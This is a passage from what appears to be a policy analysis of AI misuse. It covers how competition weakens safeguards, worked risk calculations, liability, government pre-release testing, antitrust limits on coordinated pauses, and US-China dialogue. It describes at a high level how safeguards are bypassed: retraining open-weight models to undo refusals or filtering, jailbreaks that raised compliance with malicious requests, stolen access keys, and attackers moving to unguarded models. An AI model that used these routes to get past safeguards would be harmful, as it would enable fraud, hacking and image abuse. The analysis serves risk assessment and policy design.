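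Anthropic credits Fable's safeguards for the model's absence from reported misuse cases, at least for hacking. Fable withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July, which independently supports this explanation, and Z.ai's change of plan is direct evidence that the safeguards deterred one attacker. Fable's absence adds little evidence by itself. It will be stronger evidence if Fable is still absent after a full reporting period, and stronger still if an Opus model released at about the same time appears often in reported cases.

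Even if the safeguards turn out to be the reason, that wouldn't establish that Fable's safeguards reduced harm, because attackers could use Opus and Sonnet instead, and they stole millions of records with them. Safeguards on one model can push attackers to another model from the same company. Unless the developer also protects its older models, strong safeguards on its best model prevent only the damage that attackers couldn't have done with the older ones.

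### Safeguards on open-weight models

A downloaded open-weight model has only two safeguards: refusals, which further training can undo, and filtered training data. Filtering is harder to undo, but AISI warns that it may not survive further training either. The developers of Wan, an open-weight video model, reported that they had filtered out all inappropriate content. Yet Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, attribute to Wan 66.5% of the fake sexual videos they found on one board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Users had trained the model further on the kind of content that had been filtered out.

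The same study shows that recalling models would achieve little. Cui and colleagues found 1,451 models that their publishers had described as sexual, and nearly all the links to them led to one public archive. Of the models shared there, 63% had disappeared from their original hosting site at least once but remained available to download.

Government tests have also found that some open-weight models readily comply with malicious requests before anyone alters the models. In September 2025 NIST reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This reflects the developer's choices as well as openness, because a developer can train an open-weight model to refuse. Such training is worthwhile even though users can undo it, since many casual users won't bother.

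### Which models criminals choose

Open-weight models are the main tools used on the 4chan board. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos over 41 days in early 2026, 56% of which depicted people who weren't celebrities. Software that estimates which model made an image attributed 42.4% of the fully generated pictures to the Stable Diffusion family, whose models are free to download. Some users also posted links to closed services, including Grok.

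Hackers often work hard to get access to closed models, even though free alternatives exist. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen access keys, which let criminals run attacks at a victim's expense and under the victim's name. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Another group sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude but was secretly a different model, and its software stole the customers' passwords. Few people would buy such access if everyone thought the free alternatives were just as good.

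Both sources are biased, since Anthropic sees only people who want to use Claude, and 4chan's users had gathered on a board with few rules. Still, the difference makes sense, because an old image model is good enough to make a fake nude, while a hacker benefits from the best model available. Displacement to open-weight models should therefore be nearly complete for skilled image abusers but only partial for hackers, at least until open-weight models catch up some months later.

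Most people on the 4chan board had no such skill. They posted a photograph and waited for one of a small group of producers to fulfil the request. The busiest producer made 780 items, and the whole board averaged about 590 a day. At its peak, Grok was posting some 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, more than 300 times as many. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 4chan material is more explicit and nobody can count what people make in private, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Unprotected models had been free for years, but large numbers of people joined in only once there was an easy, public tool. For casual abuse, then, weaker safeguards on a popular product do lead to more harm, even when unguarded tools already exist.

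### The case for openness

The freedom that makes open-weight models hard to protect also makes them useful. Although Gleave worries about the weakest model, he calls capable open-weight models a big benefit to independent researchers and adds that having many developers avoids concentrating power. For example, Fontana and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on their own computers to search 50,000 conversations for abuse. They didn't need a developer's approval, and no developer could withdraw the model halfway through. Defenders benefit too. A hospital that wasn't among the organisations with access to Mythos Preview can still use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own systems.

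Supporters of openness also ask assessors to compare a new release with the tools people already have. By that standard, another image generator on a par with Stable Diffusion adds very little risk, while the first downloadable model with a new hacking ability may add a lot. The request is fair, but the comparison can go wrong if it covers only capabilities. An assessor who had looked only at what Grok could do would have put its marginal risk near zero, because nudify sites already did the same. Yet Grok added convenience and an audience. A sound comparison has to include the price, the skill required and how many people a tool reaches.

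Gleave proposes instead that every model above a set level of dangerous ability should have safeguards, whatever else is on the market. He would let that level rise as society becomes better prepared. The two standards conflict once one such model is available without safeguards. A tenth unprotected model passes the marginal test because it gives attackers almost nothing new, but it fails Gleave's. Which standard is better depends on whether the tenth model's users would otherwise have used one of the first nine. Skilled attackers would have found those anyway, so the marginal test is about right for them. It fails for people who would never have looked for such a model, and a tenth model that reaches them through a popular app can do more harm than the other nine combined.

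## A worked calculation of how speed and competition change the risk

This example uses invented numbers to show how faster progress and weaker safeguards combine. Suppose attackers attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year (N), a capable model helps with 10% of those attempts (g), and that help raises the chance of success by two percentage points (u). AI then adds 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 2 successful attacks a year. In the other rows of the table, progress raises u to five points, competition leads developers to relax their safeguards until g reaches 20%, or both happen.

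| Invented scenario | g | u | Added successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 2 points | 2 |
| Faster progress | 10% | 5 points | 5 |
| Weaker safeguards | 20% | 2 points | 4 |
| Both | 20% | 5 points | 10 |

Progress alone adds three attacks and competition alone adds two, so adding both to the baseline of two would give seven. The other three come from the 100 extra attempts that now get help. Each of these gains five percentage points instead of two, and 100 × 0.03 = 3.

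This makes it hard to divide the increase between competition and faster progress. Without competition the total would fall from 10 to 5, and without the faster progress it would fall from 10 to 4. Competition therefore seems responsible for five attacks and progress for six, although together they added only eight. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem in their cyber models by dividing each increase according to the logarithm of each factor's growth. Here u grew 2.5 times and g doubled, so progress accounts for 57% of the increase and competition for 43%. These shares add up to 100%, but a government deciding whether to act on competition needs to know that removing it would prevent five attacks.

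### When an unguarded model is already available

Now suppose that a second model is just as capable and has no safeguards, and that 60% of attackers are able to use it. The first developer's safeguards make a difference only to the other 40%. If one in five of those can get past them, the share of attackers who get help from either model is

**0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 68%**

With u at five points, AI adds 34 attacks. If the first developer tightens its safeguards until only one in ten gets through, the share falls to 64% and the total to 32. That improvement prevents two attacks, compared with five when there was no other model. Even perfect safeguards on the first developer's model would leave 30. If the unguarded model instead reached only 30% of attackers, the total would fall from 34 to 22.

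Tighter safeguards prevent no attacks if everyone who can get past them can also run the unguarded model. If the unguarded model were less capable, raising the chance of success by four percentage points instead of five, the first developer's tighter safeguards would prevent slightly more attacks, 2.6.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, made a similar calculation in dollars for hacking with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Their central estimates of the harm it would add in a year depend heavily on how the developer releases it:

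- open weights: $135.8 billion
- public access through the developer's service: $67.9 billion
- public access with safety filters: $39.3 billion
- access for vetted users only: $0.32 billion

When each release is considered by itself, as in this calculation, vetting users instead of opening the service to everyone seems to prevent more than $67 billion of harm a year. But much of that harm happens anyway once a comparable open-weight model is available, because many of the attackers whom the vetting turns away can use that model instead.

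### A rare catastrophe

The same formula works for an event that may never happen. Suppose somebody tries to start a deadly epidemic once a year, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success without AI, so the expected rate is one epidemic every thousand years. If a model's help raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points (u) and reaches 10% of attempts (g), AI adds 0.0002 expected epidemics a year, or one every 5,000 years. If progress raises u to 0.5 points and competition raises g to 20%, AI adds 0.001 a year, which doubles the original risk.

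If such an epidemic would cost $10 trillion, AI adds $10 billion a year in expected harm. The ten ordinary attacks in the first table, at an invented $5 million each, add $50 million. The expected harm from the epidemic is 200 times as large, and it would still be larger if the epidemic cost anything above $50 billion. Even a century without such an epidemic would be weak evidence of whether the risk had doubled.

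### Which input matters most

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the result. The input with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values therefore matters most. The table starts from the scenario with 10 added attacks at $5 million each, or $50 million a year, and changes one input at a time. The ranges are invented but meant to be plausible for hacking.

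| Input | Range | Added harm per year | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 500 to 2,000 | $25 million to $100 million | Partial, because failed attempts often go unrecorded |
| Share who get help (g) | 5% to 68% | $12.5 million to $170 million | Tests of safeguards, which mostly count attempts and not people |
| Uplift (u) | 1 to 10 points | $10 million to $100 million | Practice networks and expert estimates |
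| Harm per attack (H) | $2 million to $10 million | $20 million to $100 million | Reported losses and surveys of victims |

The share who get help, g, matters most here because its upper value comes from the scenario with an unguarded model. Murray and colleagues in effect set g to 100% in their cyber models, reasoning that determined attackers could get past most safeguards in 2025. Using 100% here would raise the $50 million to $250 million.

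Access also has the largest effect in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues. Moving from open weights to vetted users cuts the harm by a factor of more than 400. Replacing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which was less successful in a simulated attack on a company network, cuts the harm only from $67.9 billion to $55.9 billion. But their multipliers for access are guesses that aren't based on any measurements. Measuring how often impostors pass identity checks and how often jailbreaks work against real monitoring would improve the estimate most.

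Their evidence on uplift is better but hard to apply. In the more recent of two evaluations, Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs, and they used that 60% as its chance of success against large companies. When they instead multiplied estimates for each step of such an attack, they got 8.4%. They acknowledge this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it.

Total losses are the best documented quantity, though still uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. H must be the average loss, which can be far from the typical loss. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $1 billion, the typical loss is $1 million but the average is about $11 million. A survey that missed the $1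 billion attack would underestimate H by a factor of about eleven.

For engineered epidemics, none of the inputs is based on a record of past attacks. Righetti estimates that a successful attack would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply their method to biology, but decided there was too little evidence to produce a number.

### Errors in combining estimates

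When data are missing, assessors ask experts, and it is easy to forget later that the answers are opinions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecasts implied a u of 15 percentage points, which would add 30 successes a year with 1,000 attempts and g at 20%. The trial found no uplift in its main outcome, though it could have missed an uplift of a few points. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions, with median forecasts of 30% success with the internet alone and 40% with language models as well.

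Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, also reports a median of 0.3% from its experts for the yearly risk of a similar epidemic, and 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical abilities. Both 0.3% figures are forecasts rather than measured rates, and the middle half of the answers that Parry and colleagues collected ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

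An assessor shouldn't treat uplift in a laboratory as an equal rise in the risk of an attack. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a later trial in which models raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Overlapping categories cause a different error, which is counting the same damage twice. Murray and colleagues' model of criminals who steal and sell passwords includes damage from the buyers' ransomware attacks, and some of their other models cover ransomware directly. If password theft causes $30 million in damage and ransomware causes $60 million, and $20 million appears in both figures, the total is $70 million, not $90 million.

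Treating inputs as independent can make an estimate too low or too high. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all attackers would succeed at each. If the steps were independent, only 3% would complete all five. But a group that manages the first step is probably skilled. If its chance at each later step is 90%, then 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 33%, of attackers succeed. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recommend no single method but note that simpler models often miss such links. Bayesian networks can represent them by making each step's probability depend on earlier steps, but experts then have to estimate many more numbers, which they find hard to do well.

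Righetti's estimate shows how a calculation can err in the other direction, by overstating the risk. In the scenario where AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. If they were all equally likely to try, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise elevenfold too, from 0.15% to about 1.65%. Righetti's figure is lower, about 1%, because most of the newly capable people lack a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes such people are much less likely to attempt an attack.

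Leaving out better defence can also make estimates too high. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attempts would succeed without AI, and attackers' use of AI adds 10. If defenders use the same model to cut every attempt's chance of success by 15%, the total falls from 110 to about 94, fewer than the 100 without AI. Murray and colleagues left defence out of their cyber models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They may be right for a while, but the omission makes their estimates less reliable for later years.

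Anterola and colleagues tested how much leaving out defence affects their estimate of $67.9 billion. About $50 billion of it comes from phishing, email scams and other common attacks, where they think defenders' AI is most advanced. If better defence offset half of the harm from these attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it offset three quarters, to $30.7 billion. Even if it offset all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, so their conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year doesn't depend on leaving defence out.

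### When to add and when to multiply

An assessor should multiply when an attack needs every part to succeed, and add when the parts are separate losses that don't overlap. Alternative routes need a third rule. If a burglar of computer networks has a 40% chance of getting in with a phishing message and an independent 30% chance through a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is

**1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%**

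Adding would give 70%, which counts the cases where both work twice. Multiplying would give 12%, the chance that both work.

Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts has three parts. Harm usually requires all three, but the score adds them rather than multiplying them, so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim yet doesn't score zero. Guru and colleagues also describe an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplying would give zero because the user has no harmful intent, but the model has still produced a dangerous tool.

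Suppose each part is scored from 0 to 10. The malware builder scores 9 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Another account scores 6 on all three. Both sets of scores add up to 18, but their products are 0 and 216. An investigator is right to look at both accounts, but the equal sums don't mean that they will cause equal harm.

Entering zero in the malware case is partly a mistake, because malware with no known victim could still harm someone. If it has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss, multiplying the two gives an expected harm of $100,000. Addition is useful when investigators have to act before they can estimate that chance.

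An additive score is a poor way to decide how much effort to put into safeguards. In the first scenario, cutting g from 20% to 10% prevents two attacks when u is two points and five when u is five points. An additive score would improve by the same amount in both cases, even though better safeguards prevent more harm on a more capable model.

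## Measures against competitive pressure on safeguards

In the delay example, waiting a month to improve safeguards cost a developer with a close rival $100 million in sales and saved it $40 million in payments to victims. A measure has to close that $60 million gap. It can make the rival wait too, which reduces the lost sales, or make the developer pay for more of the harm. A measure that does neither may still reduce misuse, but developers will gain as much as before by weakening their safeguards.

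### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies with leading models should set up under it:

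- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

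A signatory therefore keeps whatever it gains by rushing a release. The audits could still help developers in a stag hunt, who would wait if they were sure that their rivals were waiting. But an audit could reassure them only if they saw the results, and Gan points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish them. Publishing even a short verdict on each model would make the accord more useful with little added burden.

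It also leaves out some important developers. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

### Common legal duties

A law can require every developer in a market to take the same precautions. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the American state laws in the table.

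| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
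| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft |

The state laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do. This makes it harder to cut testing secretly, but the laws don't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply with a weak framework. They wouldn't have prevented the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made to their frameworks, because both companies announced them. The Illinois audits should show whether a company does what it promised, but they don't ensure that its promises are adequate.

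Penalties under the RAISE Act are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, compared with the $60 million gap in the delay example. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, and a 20% chance of incurring it would offset the gap. But the EU's duties are broad, and a regulator would have to show that releasing a month early had breached one of them.

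The federal government has meanwhile been trying to remove state AI laws. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that an executive order in December 2025 created a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge, and linked that process to federal grants. A month later the Justice Department set up a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them, according to Crowell's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026).

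Replacing the state laws with one strong national law would strengthen the common rule, because every American developer would face the same duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes transparency duties, independent audits and whistleblower protections. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing anything comparable, careful developers would again have to rely on their rivals to maintain safeguards voluntarily.

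Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Compulsory testing and audits would probably help most against misuse, because they would also apply to careless competitors.

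### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for more of the harm. In the delay example, the developer waits if it expects to pay for at least 25% of the harm. Suppose victims can identify the model and win in court in only one case out of five. If the developer pays exactly what they lost, it bears 20% of the harm and still releases early. Courts would have to award 1.25 times the victims' losses to change its decision. If victims won only one case in twenty, the award would have to be five times their losses.

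Courts may hesitate to award such multiples, and victims of misuse face a further difficulty because a criminal's deliberate act can break the legal link between a company's carelessness and the harm. Legislators could make these cases easier by defining a standard of care, such as screening requests for help with pathogens, and holding a developer responsible for attacks that the missing safeguard would probably have stopped. Developers would then have a reason to pay for the safeguard, since they would know that meeting the standard protected them.

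The current administration is wary of this approach, at least where children are concerned. According to Mondaq's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the framework urges Congress to protect minors without creating open-ended liability that could lead to excessive litigation.

Liability cannot cover the damage in the worst cases, because a developer worth $50 billion can pay for at most 0.5% of a $10 trillion epidemic before it goes bankrupt. Liability is better suited to fraud, fake images and ordinary hacking, where a company can pay for the damage. Preventing catastrophes requires rules that apply before release.

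### Government testing before release

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before their public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The reviews cover cybersecurity, misuse and other threats to national security. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking all developers for early access. The final order set the voluntary review period at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

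Voluntary testing can increase competitive pressure. If one developer holds a model back for 30 days of government testing and a rival releases without waiting, the rival gets a month's head start. Requiring every developer to wait prevents any of them from losing customers to a domestic rival because of the delay. Failing the test also has to have consequences, because a developer that can release a failed model anyway has little reason to fix it.

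In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, because they move so slowly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants compulsory tests for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

David Sacks, the former Trump official, called this a "DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Kahn is right, but Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable. An agency that can test two models at a time, for 30 days each, can handle about 24 a year. If developers submitted 36 a year, the backlog would grow by six months of work every year. The agency would need enough staff to keep up, or a quicker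 check for models similar to ones it has already tested.

The administration's review process creates another problem. The administration met leading developers on 4 August to discuss how it would vet models, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it had no plans to publish the framework. Only selected companies would know the details. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a coalition of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework.

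Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing the biological test questions would help developers train for the test and might help attackers too. But the government could publish the rules, the deadlines and the consequences of failing without revealing the questions. If it doesn't publish these, new companies can't prepare, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat every company alike.

### Sharing information about attackers

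Developers can also help one another catch attackers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists information sharing, joint safety tests and pooled resources as forms of cooperation that could reduce the worst risks. The June order set up a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, according to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (Crowell, 2026). The clearinghouse helps defenders, but it isn't a system for sharing the names of banned users or the jailbreaks they found.

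Such a system could lower g considerably. In the earlier example of bans, an attacker had a 24% chance of getting dangerous help before losing an account. If five developers with equally good models and safeguards don't share their bans, an attacker who tries each in turn has a 74% chance. If a ban by one immediately applies at all five, the chance stays at 24%, as long as the attacker can't come back under a new name. However, a researcher wrongly banned by one company would then lose access to all five.

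Sharing reports does little to change what a developer gains by weakening its safeguards. A careless company could even cut its own investigations and rely on its rivals' findings. A fair arrangement would require each member to contribute reports and act on those it receives. Sharing is still worthwhile because it makes good safeguards cheaper and weakens the effect of displacement.

### The antitrust problem

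Developers might try to close the gap themselves by agreeing to pause the development and release of models together, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause could easily look like an agreement of that kind.

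Safety may not be a good enough defence. An association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

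The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on the form of the agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, more if each signs a contract with a shared auditor, and most if the companies make binding agreements with one another. The commitments and checks that would make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement.

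Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the companies of reducing the value of paid subscriptions by agreeing to slow down. They want to represent paying customers across the country. Their main evidence is the public exchange on 12 September, when the heads of the other companies endorsed Amodei's essay. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The suit may fail, since endorsing an essay is different from agreeing to slow down, but it could still discourage developers from discussing even harmless cooperation.

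In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that developers needn't wait for an exemption or new legislation to start working on safety. Both are probably right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share a jailbreak or agree on a way to test classifiers without restricting what anyone sells. Under Justice Department guidance that Gan cites, qualifying joint ventures and standards work already come under the rule of reason. An agreement on when to release models is much closer to the kind that courts condemn outright.

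An antitrust waiver looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question on the issue also opposed a formal exemption, but welcomed guidance from regulators. An article in Lawfare suggests guidance that would place good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

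Guidance suits work on safeguards because it can approve particular activities without giving companies general permission to collude. However, it wouldn't have stopped the September suit, since private plaintiffs and state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. Felstead considers a binding law the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal duty isn't conspiring with its rivals. In their complaint, the subscribers don't object to companies asking for regulation, or to one company slowing down by itself.

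### Rivalry between states

Opponents of national rules argue that a country that slows its own developers lets others take the lead. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and Republicans in Congress have mostly agreed.

The argument is much stronger against limits on research than against requirements for safeguards, because a 30-day test delays sales while research inside the company continues. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, came out 64 days after the first closed model to match its general score. If the closed model had been released 30 days later, it would still have been on sale 34 days before Kimi, but a 90-day delay would have put it 26 days behind. In hacking, where Kimi lagged by about five months, even a 90-day delay would have left a lead of about two months. A compulsory test therefore need not eliminate the lead if it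 is short.

National rules have a different weakness against misuse, because attackers can download models from abroad. American safeguards don't stop attackers from using Kimi, and Chinese safeguards wouldn't stop them from using Amazon's Ergo. Each country's protection from misuse therefore depends partly on what the other allows its developers to release.

The two governments have begun to talk about this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to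 keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

Nobody can check compliance with an agreement that vague, and a pause would also be hard to check. Felstead quotes Anthropic's conditions for a pause: well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, verify that the others had stopped, and decide in advance what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes.

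Safeguards on public models are easier to verify, because testers in one country can attack the other country's products without entering its laboratories. Britain's AISI and America's NIST have already tested Chinese models. The two governments both have an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists, and they could agree that no leading model should give novices useful help with such weapons. Testers on each side could then try to get that help, and the governments could report safeguard failures through the new incident channel.

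Outside testers would learn nothing about unreleased models or versions that a developer gives its own government. Neither state seems likely to give up AI-assisted espionage, and if one did, it is hard to see how the other would know. Users can also retrain open-weight models after they pass the test, so an agreement that covered these models would have to restrict which abilities developers may release at all. Companies in both countries that rely on open releases to win users would resist that.

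### What less competition would cost

Competition between developers also brings benefits that a badly designed measure could destroy. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" that keep overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). The September plaintiffs argue that if developers agreed to hold back new models, customers would get less for the same subscription. The harm could extend well beyond subscribers, because AI investment may make up as much as 2.5% of the American economy in 2027, according to a projection Martin cites.

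Rules can also reduce competition without any agreement between companies, because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $20 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue from a developer with $10 billion in sales, but 20% from one with $100 million. New York avoids much of this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company can release a capable open-weight model. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that case, and the government could pay for small developers' tests.

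Critics suspect that strict rules would suit Anthropic, which can afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is a good reason for somebody else to write it, and for publishing the tests and thresholds so that competitors can object.

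Having fewer developers would also concentrate power. Refusals and bans don't restrain a company's own leaders, and outsiders would find it harder to detect or resist abuse by those leaders if only one or two companies had the most capable models. Rivals also check one another's safeguards, as Anthropic's staff did with GLM-5.3. If each rival had an independent 30% chance of finding and publicising a serious weakness in a competitor's model, having four rivals instead of one would raise the chance that at least one did so to 76%.

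Mergers and joint slowdowns have drawbacks that a common standard for safeguards mostly avoids. Under such a standard, developers can still compete on price, quality and research, and any developer can offer stronger protection than the law requires.
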